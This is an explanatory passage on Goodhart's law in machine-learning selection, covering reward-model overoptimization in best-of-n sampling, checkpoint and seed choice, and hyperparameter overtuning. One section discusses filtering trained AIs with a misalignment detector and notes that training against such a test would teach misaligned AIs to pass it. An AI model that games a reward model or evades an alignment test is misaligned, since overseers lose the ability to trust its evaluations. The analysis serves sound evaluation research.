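The names for these outcomes changed between the two papers. In the 2024 paper, a "weak" Goodhart's law meant that further selection was useless, and a "strong" one meant that it was harmful. In the 2025 paper, "weak" means the goal stays below its maximum, and "strong" means it goes to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi also added "benign" for the normal case, in which the correlation between measure and goal among the survivors fades to zero but the goal keeps rising.

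For normal errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula generalises the share of the lead that is real. If c is the covariance between goal and error, the share becomes

(s² + c) / (s² + e² + 2c)

When c is zero, this is the earlier formula. Their condition that the goal varies more than the error keeps the share positive, but without it the share can be negative. In the 16-model example, where s² is 1 and e² is 1.6, a covariance of −1.1 would give a share of −0.25, so each extra point of score would go with a quarter of a point less true accuracy. This can happen only if the error raises a worse model's score by more than its shortfall in true accuracy. That would be odd for a validation set, but perhaps not for a measure that rewards a bad habit.

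A high correlation across the whole pool gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may backfire, where ρ is now the correlation between measure and goal. Even at a correlation of 0.99, that would mean keeping no less than the top 14 per cent.

This problem should mostly not affect ordinary accuracy scores, because the sampling error in a count of right answers out of 1,000 is close to normal and no score can exceed 100 per cent. Heavy tails seem more likely when evaluations can break, or when the score is unbounded, as with trading profit.

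Repeated selection can also work less well when luck persists. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a performance equal to skill plus luck. Every period the worst-performing tenth left and new firms, half of them highly skilled, replaced them. When each firm drew its luck once, from a very heavy-tailed distribution, the proportion of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to nearly half. When firms drew new luck every period from the same distribution, the proportion kept rising. A program that repeatedly drops the weakest training runs based on one stored score likewise keeps each run's luck fixed. Scoring the survivors on fresh examples each round could redraw some of that luck.

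### Best-of-n sampling

More validation data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a proxy that is consistently wrong in one direction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a toy example of a recommender system whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it shows them, and a measure that underestimates this drift. They drew 100,000 random values of the system's one setting and found a correlation of 0.8 between the measure and the goal. The value that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available value scored 56,539. They don't claim that real recommenders behave this way.

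*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurement with language models. It studied best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one that scores highest under a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Best-of-n chooses among answers instead of models, but it is otherwise the same kind of selection, and it does not change the language model's weights.

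Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following

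R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold score and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the kept answers differ as a group from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is about 0.90 with 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 with about 148, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000, and report that it predicted well.

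If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so such noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from selection but showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

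The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model was a neural network of the same type as the proxies, so the exact constants are mostly of historical interest. Later papers still report the same general shape. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as a common trend in best-of-n sampling, and notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) relates the fall to the winner's curse, a similar effect in auction theory, and allows for four shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and decline from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that choosing the top answer can make matters worse if the reward model is flawed, and mentions newer variants that maximise less strongly.

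### Whether filtered random search escapes Goodhart's law

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post, argues that one kind of selection is not subject to Goodhart's law at all. Suppose that 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI, roughly one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned AIs and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains an AI, tests it, and tries another idea if the AI fails. By Bayes' rule, the first AI to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trained the AI to pass the test, the author thinks the chance would probably stay at 10 per cent, because training would teach misaligned AIs to pass.

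When a search stops at the first AI to reach a fixed pass mark, that AI is a random draw from all those that could pass, whether it took three attempts or three hundred. A pass therefore doesn't become more misleading as the search goes on, unlike the highest score among K candidates.

But it depends on ideas succeeding or failing independently, which a commenter on the post doubts. Suppose it is equally likely that 20 per cent of the ideas work and that none do. A single AI that passes the test on its first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will get a pass in both cases, so the chance that the passing AI is aligned drops to about 35 per cent. The developer ignored the earlier failures, which were evidence that none of the ideas work.

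Whether the procedure "doesn't Goodhart" also depends on what the term means. With the 16 models' spread and noise, suppose a team draws models at random until one scores at least 82 per cent. On average, the model it keeps will score 82.8 and have a true accuracy of 81.1. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this 1.7-point inflation, which comes from random search alone, as regressional Goodhart. The post uses the term more narrowly, for a breakdown in the known link between passing and being good. A fixed filter on random draws preserves that link by definition.

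But the link has to be known at the pass mark the team uses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems describe exactly this procedure, random draws filtered by a pass mark. They show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a high enough pass mark makes the surviving candidates worse. Studying the link at a moderate pass mark would not reveal this. Best-of-n sampling also draws its candidates independently, and Gao and colleagues still saw the gold score fall. The author concedes that real validation differs from the idealised search, because developers usually want the highest score they can get and use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

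The narrower claim, that selecting on a measure does less damage than training on it, is more plausible. Gradient descent can follow the measure's slope to its weak points, while random search finds only what the training ideas happen to produce. The author says overfitting to validation sets is in practice much less of a problem than overfitting to training data. Gao and colleagues' results give the claim only limited support. Besides using best-of-n, Gao and colleagues trained the language model on the proxy's scores by reinforcement learning, and the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores at a given proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

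## Picking a checkpoint or a random seed

Almost everyone who trains a neural network must choose which checkpoint to keep. Many teams also train the same recipe with several random seeds and keep the best run. In both cases the candidates differ only in training time or chance, so their true performance tends to be similar, and noise in the scores can easily determine which one is picked. Recent experiments with language models suggest that much of the apparent gain from choosing a checkpoint is luck.

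### Saving, scoring and stopping

In the simplest procedure, the team finishes the planned run, then scores every saved checkpoint on the validation set and keeps the best. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) calls this post-hoc selection and compares it with patience-based early stopping, in which the validation score also decides when the run ends. A program scores the network after each epoch, usually one pass through the training data. If the score has not beaten its previous best for a set number of epochs, called the patience, the program stops the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

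Suppose validation accuracy over six epochs is 70, 74, 76, 75, 75.5 and 75.8 per cent, and would reach 78 in the seventh. With a patience of three, the program stops after the sixth epoch and keeps the checkpoint from the third. Post-hoc selection would have kept the one from the seventh. Early stopping saves computing time, but a few unlucky scores can end the run too soon. A longer patience makes this less likely, and a patience as long as the whole run makes early stopping equivalent to post-hoc selection.

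Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a larger network on two image collections. They ran all training to its planned end, then worked out where early stopping would have halted it. When they could choose a checkpoint from the whole run, choosing by the metric that mattered, such as accuracy, often did as well as or better than choosing by validation loss. Under early stopping with a patience of 20, choosing by the metric sometimes did worse. A plausible reason is that accuracy changes in jumps. The smallest data set has 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so accuracy cannot rise by less than 0.74 points. The accuracy of a slowly improving network can therefore stay flat while its loss is still falling.

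They compared each chosen checkpoint with the one that had the highest test score in the same run. The gap resembles regret but probably overstates it, because the highest-scoring checkpoint's lead is partly luck. A team that always picked the truly best checkpoint would still often appear to have missed it.

### Thirty checkpoints are not thirty draws

Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so they mostly get the same borderline questions right. If a run's 30 checkpoints fall into ten groups of three near-identical copies, the winner's expected inflation is about 1.54 standard errors, as it would be for ten independent candidates, rather than the 2.04 for 30. Saving checkpoints twice as often would hardly change the inflation.

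Checkpoints from runs with different seeds are less alike than neighbouring checkpoints from a single run. Five runs like the one above would contain about 50 effective candidates, which would raise the expected inflation to 2.25 standard errors. In practice the inflation would be lower, because all five runs are scored on the same validation questions and share some of their errors.

### What a good seed is worth

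*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes thousands of runs with different random seeds on four data sets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each run took a language model already trained on general text and trained it further on one task. The starting weights and the order of the training data contributed about equally to the variation in scores. Some starting weights did better than others on more than one task, so the differences between seeds may not be pure luck. The study also predicts further gains from more trials, but more trials also inflate the best score more, so only fresh data can show how much of such a gain is real.

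Computer vision papers commonly reported a single run, so Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on image-recognition networks to see whether some gave radically different results. With that many seeds, a few will look exceptional by chance. The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, the best seed would beat the worst by nearly two points.

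Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that developers should optimise the seed like any other hyperparameter. He considers it risky to fix one seed for replicability, or to compare models by score distributions that come from varying only the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he reviewed used seeds in a risky way.

A good seed is a real gain if the team is choosing a model, but not if it is choosing a recipe. Suppose one seed produces a model that is truly two points better than the recipe's average. Users of that model get the two points, but a reader who repeats the recipe with a new seed should expect only the average. If the team publishes that run as the recipe's result, it overstates the recipe by two points, however large the test set was. The team can discover this only by training with more seeds.

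Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors, calculates how many seeds a fair comparison of two recipes needs:

n ≈ 7.84 × 2σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds for each recipe, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Verma's runs had a σ of about 5 points, so a 5-point difference needs 16 seeds and a 2-point difference needs nearly 100. Reducing the variation helps as much as adding runs; one of Verma's set-ups had about a third of the usual σ and needed about seven seeds instead of 56. Verma also applied the calculation to earlier results and withdrew one because it rested on a single seed.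 It was a claim that a compressed 4-bit number format did not reduce quality.

### Peaks that shrank

Verma also trained a search agent, a language model that answers questions by querying a collection of documents, and at first used about 36 questions from each of several data sets to choose its checkpoints. The checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7 per cent on TriviaQA and 41.7 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 500 questions from each set, the same checkpoint scored 55.6 and 35.0 per cent, and the ranking of nearby checkpoints changed.

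With 36 questions, each answer is worth 2.8 points. A score of 66.7 per cent means 24 right answers, and a model with a true accuracy of 55.6 per cent would average 20. The standard error at that accuracy is

√(0.556 × 0.444 / 36)

or 8.3 points. The drop of 11.1 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, roughly the luck one would expect in the best of six or seven independent candidates. The 6.7-point drop on Natural Questions is about 0.8 standard errors, or the best of three. Choosing among a handful of effectively different checkpoints would be enough to explain both.

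Selection may not fully explain the earlier drops, though. A later evaluation of the same model, also on 500 questions per data set, gave an overall score of 23.1 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent in the first. Sampling error can hardly explain that gap, so something in the procedure must have changed. Verma has not settled which result is right. A similar change may have contributed to the earlier drops.

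Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, isolated the effect of selection more cleanly, using 75 completed runs in which language models with up to 14 billion parameters had learned from worked examples, mostly in mathematics. Each run had between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and the best and worst typically differed by 3.5 points. For each run, they split the test questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the others, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from scoring the checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it.

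Selection does not always inflate the reported score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used the same 100 prompts to choose checkpoints and to report results, and checked for inflation with 200 random splits. Scores on the held-out prompts matched the reported scores in every setting. Such a match would be expected if one checkpoint were far enough ahead to win without luck.

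### When the score measures the wrong thing

Chang and colleagues also ran a comparison that helps separate noise from a wrong proxy. They chose checkpoints on 32 validation examples and then on the full validation set, which had about 310 examples for mathematics and 1,024 for commonsense questions. They compared three scores: the accuracy of the model's written answers, validation loss, and agreement, which is how often a checkpoint gave the most common answer among all the checkpoints in its run. Agreement requires no answer key. The table shows each choice's accuracy on new test questions minus the last checkpoint's, in percentage points. The rows for 32 examples are the full-set results minus the published benefit of using the larger set.

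| Score used to choose | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 32 examples | −0.31 | −0.78 |
| Accuracy, full set | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Agreement, 32 examples | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Agreement, full set | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Loss, 32 examples | −0.75 | −1.38 |
| Loss, full set | −0.70 | −0.96 |

With only 32 examples, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy did worse on average than keeping the last one, because the last checkpoint was already a fairly good default and noisy scores led to worse choices. Using ten times as many examples removed this disadvantage in mathematics but produced no clear gain over the last checkpoint. When checkpoints were chosen by validation loss instead, the larger set improved the mathematics results by only 0.05 points, leaving them 0.70 points behind the last checkpoint. This suggests that noise was not the main problem with validation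 loss, since the extra examples should then have helped more.

Validation loss can mislead because, unlike accuracy, it depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, and further training raises its probability for the right answer on each of them from 0.90 to 0.95. On the remaining question, the probability of the right answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the 99 improvements lower the average loss by 0.054, but the fall on the remaining question raises it by 0.069. A team that selects on loss keeps the earlier checkpoint, although the later one gives the same answers and is more confident in the 99 correct ones.

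Training reward can be an even worse guide. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. Verma's search agent earned reward for correct answers and for good habits, such as basing its answers on the documents it found. In one run, the reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The inner loop caused this failure, but an outer loop that chose checkpoints by reward would not have detected it.

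Even the right metric can mislead if the team measures it under the wrong conditions. A 14-billion-parameter model that Verma trained beat the original by 16.7 points when both gave their single most likely answer, but lost by 23.6 points when both reasoned at length first. A team should therefore validate a model in the mode people will use, preferably on questions like the ones they will ask.

### Steadier scores

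The simplest remedy is a validation set large enough to separate the leading checkpoints. Verma recommends at least 500 questions. For a single score near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 4.4 points with 500 questions and 16.3 points with 36. When two checkpoints answer the same questions, the margin on the difference between their scores depends on how many questions only one of them gets right. If that happens on 10 per cent of 500 questions, the margin is about 2.8 points. This is precise enough to reject a bad checkpoint but not to rank good ones, which often differ by only half a point.

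Another option is to average each checkpoint's score with those of its neighbours. This smooths out brief dips and spikes in the model's performance. But if every checkpoint is scored on the same validation questions, neighbouring scores share most of their sampling error, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part. Averaging works better when each checkpoint is scored on new questions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, use a window of this kind. Their method needs no validation set, because it relies on records that reinforcement learning already produces:

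1. For each checkpoint, take the training questions from the preceding 100 steps, with eight answers to each.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty about each question by the average negative log-probability of the words in its answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent of the questions.
4. Average the rewards on those questions, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

The method is based on the idea that success on hard questions is better evidence of a model's ability than success on easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three models with at most about a billion parameters, three training sets and four mathematics benchmarks. It came first or tied for first in 20 of the 36 combinations, compared with seven for the last checkpoint. On one of the training sets, choosing by reward on separate validation questions never came first. Those questions resembled the training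 data, while the benchmarks contained other kinds of problems, so distribution shift may be part of the reason.

The evidence for the method is fairly weak, however. Each combination had only three seeds, and many of the differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. The method also requires somebody to choose what share of questions to keep. Nguyen and colleagues chose the share that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, one of their four benchmarks, so the method's results on that benchmark partly reflect that choice. Keeping 3 per cent of the roughly 800 questions in a window leaves only about 24, fewer than in Verma's small evaluation, although each has eight answers.

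Weight averaging combines the weights of several checkpoints into one model, which avoids having to choose a single checkpoint. Chang and colleagues mention it as a related method but did not test it. A team that tries several combinations and keeps the highest-scoring one has started another outer loop.

### A rule fixed in advance

A team can also write down its selection rule before it sees any scores, so that it can't switch to whichever measure ranks a favourite checkpoint highest. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes such a rule for a small Tamil language model. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to come within one point of an earlier public version on translation in both directions, do at least as well at calling software tools, and pass every item in two short tests, one on the model's identity and one on its replies to people in crisis. The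 team would then take the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best score on a set of 100 chat prompts. Treating scores within two points as ties is sensible because it stops a tiny lead from deciding the choice.

No checkpoint qualified. The late ones, from step 700 to step 1,029, failed only one item, an identity test in which a user falsely claims that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The team waived that item and chose step 700. The waiver did not favour one late checkpoint over another, since all of them had failed the item, but the team decided on it after seeing the results, and the released model still has the fault. The rule also made it easy for a model to fail by chance. The two tests had 25 items between them, and a model that handled each item correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 25 only 28 per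 cent of the time.

The scores behind such a rule can also be noisy. Another language model judged the chat replies. On an earlier set of 100 prompts, it rated 57 of one checkpoint's replies usable in its first pass, then 46, 49 and 52 in three later passes over the same replies. A two-point tolerance is small compared with those swings. Scores also varied between seeds. In a two-seed pilot, the chosen training mix averaged half a point above the control on the chat prompts, but it was 4.3 points behind with one seed. It must have been about five points ahead with the other, and the final run continued from that seed's pilot.

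A separate test was better protected from these choices. The team didn't run any model on its 100 further prompts until it had chosen step 700, and it required a clear preference for step 700 over each of two earlier checkpoints. The judge preferred step 700 to one of them, the public version, by a net 30 points (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 45). The margin over the other was only 3 points (interval −12.5 to 18.5), so step 700 failed the test. Kumaresan and colleagues released it anyway, and they list that decision and the waiver among five departures from their plans.

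## Searching for hyperparameters

Differences in score between random seeds or neighbouring checkpoints are mostly luck, but hyperparameters can make a large real difference. A network trained with too high a learning rate, for example, may learn nothing. Searching over hyperparameters can therefore improve a model more than searching over seeds, but the results are harder to interpret because a higher validation score usually reflects both real improvement and luck.

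### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Suppose a team wants to set the learning rate and the weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training to discourage memorisation. In grid search, the team lists a few values for each hyperparameter, trains a model with every combination and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Three values of each require nine runs. The number of runs rises quickly with more hyperparameters, and five values for each of six hyperparameters would require 15,625.

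In random search, the team specifies a range for each hyperparameter. A program draws a value from each range, trains a model, records its validation score and repeats until the budget runs out. This often works better than a grid because some hyperparameters matter much more than others. If weight decay hardly affects the result, a three-by-three grid of learning rates and weight decays tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine.

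Neither method uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. The scores only determine the winner at the end. Bayesian optimisation does use them:

1. The program trains and scores a few configurations, often random ones.
2. It fits a surrogate model, which predicts the validation score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number, and the program picks the configuration for which that number is highest.
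4. The program trains and scores that configuration, adds the result to its records and returns to step 2.

A simple acquisition function might add the predicted score to its standard deviation. A configuration with a prediction of 82 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5 points gets 82.5. One with a prediction of 81 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 83, so the program tries it first. *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026) describes a variant, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which instead estimates how likely a configuration is to beat a threshold based on past scores.

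*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) cites a comparison in which grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation each had 100,000 seconds to tune seven hyperparameters of a small language model. The test perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 94.6 for grid search, 81.5 for random search and 69.3 for Bayesian optimisation. As a rough guide, the paper says random search works for up to about five hyperparameters, and Bayesian optimisation often breaks down above 100. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) says grid and random search remain widely used because they are simple and robust. Other methods stop weak runs early or change hyperparameters during training.

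### Overfitting the selection score

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argued that a search can overfit its validation score in much the same way as training overfits the training data. They split the expected squared error of a selection score into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the score is from the truth on average over many possible data sets, and variance is how much it changes from one data set to another. Statisticians often recommend cross-validation because it has little bias, but Cawley and Talbot say low variance is at least as important for choosing a model. A score that underestimates every configuration by exactly three points still ranks them correctly, while a noisy score that is right on average can put the wrong one first. A search for the highest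 noisy score will tend to find configurations that benefit from the noise.

One experiment used 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each. A program adjusted the hyperparameters of a classifier step by step to lower its cross-validation error. That error kept falling on average, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps were fitting chance features of the sample.

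They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. Both versions used the distance between two examples to judge how similar they were. The simple version had one hyperparameter for how quickly similarity fell with distance, and the flexible version had a separate one for every input feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so a perfect search could never do worse with the flexible version. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible version was significantly better only on the one with the most training examples.

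On eight of the 13 data sets, the flexible version had a better cross-validation score than the simple version but a higher test error. The largest difference was on a heart disease data set with 170 training examples and 13 features. The flexible version's cross-validation loss was 37.0, compared with 42.6 for the simple version, but its test error was 22.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent. The extra hyperparameters let the search fit more of the noise in the score.

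### Fifty million hyperparameters

Lorraine and colleagues took this to an extreme. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on only 50 CIFAR-10 images and used another 50 for validation. Instead of one weight decay for the whole network, they gave every weight its own, which made more than 50 million hyperparameters. Random search could never explore so many, so they used gradient descent. Their program alternated between two steps:

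1. Adjust the weights to lower the training loss.
2. Estimate how a small change in each hyperparameter would change the trained weights, and therefore the validation loss, then adjust all the hyperparameters to lower that loss.

The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the validation images but did much worse on the test set. It had effectively trained on the validation images, although no weight was updated directly from them. A search over one shared weight decay couldn't do this, because changing it affects every weight at once and gives little control over the prediction for any particular image.

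The number of hyperparameters matters only if the search can use them. There are 10⁵⁰ ways to assign ten classes to 50 images, so a few thousand random settings of 50 million weight decays would be very unlikely to include one that classifies every image correctly. Gradient descent can find one because it gets information about every hyperparameter at each step.

With more data, a large number of hyperparameters can be harmless or even slightly useful. Lorraine and colleagues also tuned a language model on a standard collection of text. Increasing the number of hyperparameters from seven to about 1.7 million improved validation perplexity by 1.04 and test perplexity by 0.26, so about a quarter of the validation gain carried over to the test set. In another experiment, they found that reserving the usual 10 per cent or so of the data for validation worked well with one hyperparameter, but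 searches over many needed a larger share. It was then important to retrain the model on all the data after the search.

### Measuring overtuning

Many searches end with an inflated score but still find a good configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore distinguished between several kinds of failure. Their "meta-overfitting" is score inflation, here the final leader's true error minus its validation error. Their "test regret" compares the final leader with the best configuration the search tried. Overtuning compares it only with earlier leaders:

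overtuning = true error of the final leader − lowest true error of any leader so far

For example, suppose a search tries four configurations in this order:

| Configuration | Validation error | True error | Leads when tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | Yes |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | Yes |
| 3 | 19 | 16.5 | No |
| 4 | 17 | 19.5 | Yes |

The search selects configuration 4. Its meta-overfitting is 2.5 points. Its test regret is 3 points because configuration 3 was better, and its overtuning is 1.5 points because the team would have had a better model, configuration 2, if it had stopped after two runs.

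Schneider and colleagues also defined relative overtuning, which divides overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. In the example this is 1.5/3, or 0.5, so half of the improvement was lost. A value above 1 means the search ended with a configuration worse than its first, which they call severe overtuning.

A reanalysis covered seven published collections of hyperparameter searches (FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, reshuffling and PD1). Each collection recorded validation and test results for many configurations, taken from random searches or from grids that could stand in for them. About 60 per cent of the runs had no overtuning, and 70 per cent had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10 per cent had severe overtuning. The collections differed widely. FCNet had almost no overtuning, while in TabRepo and reshuffling more than half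 of the runs had some and more than 15 per cent had severe overtuning.

These shares leave out about 38.5 per cent of all runs, in which no leader improved on the first configuration's test result by at least 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point for accuracy. Relative overtuning is calculated by dividing by that improvement, so it becomes unstable or undefined when the improvement is very small or zero. Severe overtuning occurred in 10 per cent of the remaining runs, or about 6 per cent of all runs. The true share is at least that and could be considerably higher, because the excluded runs include those whose first configuration was the best leader, and many of these could have ended worse than they started.

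The test sets were also finite, so the measured test errors were noisy. The lowest of several noisy errors tends to underestimate the true error, which makes overtuning look somewhat larger than it is.

### What makes overtuning worse

The reshuffling collection was the most useful for finding causes, because its designers varied the conditions systematically. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of its random searches, each with 500 configurations, on ten two-class data sets. They fitted one statistical model to the odds that a search had any overtuning and another to the size of the relative overtuning where it occurred. The table shows their coefficients as multipliers, so 0.5 means that the odds or the size is halved. The last two rows come from a smaller comparison of searches with 250 configurations.

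| Change | Odds of overtuning | Size where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.00 | 14.8 |
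| HEBO instead of random search | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | 1.21 | 0.77 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and log loss penalises confident wrong answers. Elastic net is a simple linear method, while CatBoost combines many decision trees. HEBO and SMAC3 are programs for Bayesian optimisation.

More data and more careful validation reduced overtuning, as Cawley and Talbot's argument would suggest. The effect of the metric is less clear, because overtuning was least common when the metric was accuracy but larger when it did occur. Longer searches had more overtuning, though the effect levelled off. The large multipliers for CatBoost are consistent with the idea that flexible methods give a search more noise to exploit, but tree-based methods were among the more robust in some other collections.

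Agbaria looked for the same problems in small language models. The thesis covers 16 combinations of model, task and search method, with 30 searches of 30 configurations for each, and reports both meta-overfitting and overtuning in every combination. But overtuning can't be negative, so a single affected search is enough to make the average positive. Both also increased as the searches went on, which is more informative.

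### Whether Bayesian optimisation overfits more

When a search uses earlier scores to choose new configurations, errors in those scores can affect the choice. If a quirk of the validation set favours small learning rates, Bayesian optimisation will try more of them, and the same quirk may inflate the new scores. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) calls this adaptive overfitting and distinguishes it from selection-based overfitting, which comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores and also affects random search.

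They ran both methods 100 times on each of 64 data sets, with 250 configurations per search. To separate the two effects, they measured the gap between validation and test scores for every configuration a search proposed, not just the one it selected. Random search draws each configuration independently, so its average gap should stay near zero. If the average gap grows during Bayesian optimisation, the search must be moving towards configurations whose validation scores overstate their test performance.

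The gap grew significantly on 25 of 29 data sets with two classes and 16 of 19 with more classes, but on only three of 16 regression data sets, where the model predicts a number. On adult, a census data set, the last configurations that Bayesian optimisation proposed had validation scores about 0.8 points too high on average. The winning configuration's score was 2.2 points too high, because selection inflated it further.

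A larger validation set reduced the inflation, but less so for Bayesian optimisation than for random search. On the adult dataset, the inflation in the winning model's score was 1.1 times as large for Bayesian optimisation as for random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times as large with 5,000. The second ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because random search had little inflation with 5,000 examples. Bayesian optimisation still found better models than random search.

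Schneider and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Bayesian optimisation had slightly higher odds of some overtuning, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred. HEBO also had about 0.2 points less test regret than random search, while SMAC3's difference was too small to be significant. Bayesian optimisation therefore seems to overstate its winner's performance more than random search does, but to choose a model at least as good. A team that wants a good model should usually prefer Bayesian optimisation, as long as the team measures the winner on new data.

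### Tuning on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters on the test set, but people often do it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several well-known examples. The developers of BERT, a language model, chose their best runs on the development sets of GLUE tasks, whose test answers are not public. The official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the checkpoint with the highest score on the images that researchers commonly use as a test set.

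To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small one-dimensional version of the digits data) and three GLUE tasks. They used eight network designs per benchmark and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each design:

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from a common pool.
2. Train models with 30 random configurations and score each on both the validation and the test set.
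3. Pick one winner by validation score and another by test score.
4. Subtract the first winner's test score from the second's.

Both picks come from the same 30 models, so the gap measures only the effect of choosing on the test set. The table gives the range of average gaps across the eight designs, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average gap | Runs with no gap | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
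| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48.3% | None |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41.2% | None |
| CoLA (GLUE) | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20.0% | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (GLUE) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 12.9% | One neighbouring pair |
| RTE (GLUE) | 1.26 to 2.81 | 25.8% | None |

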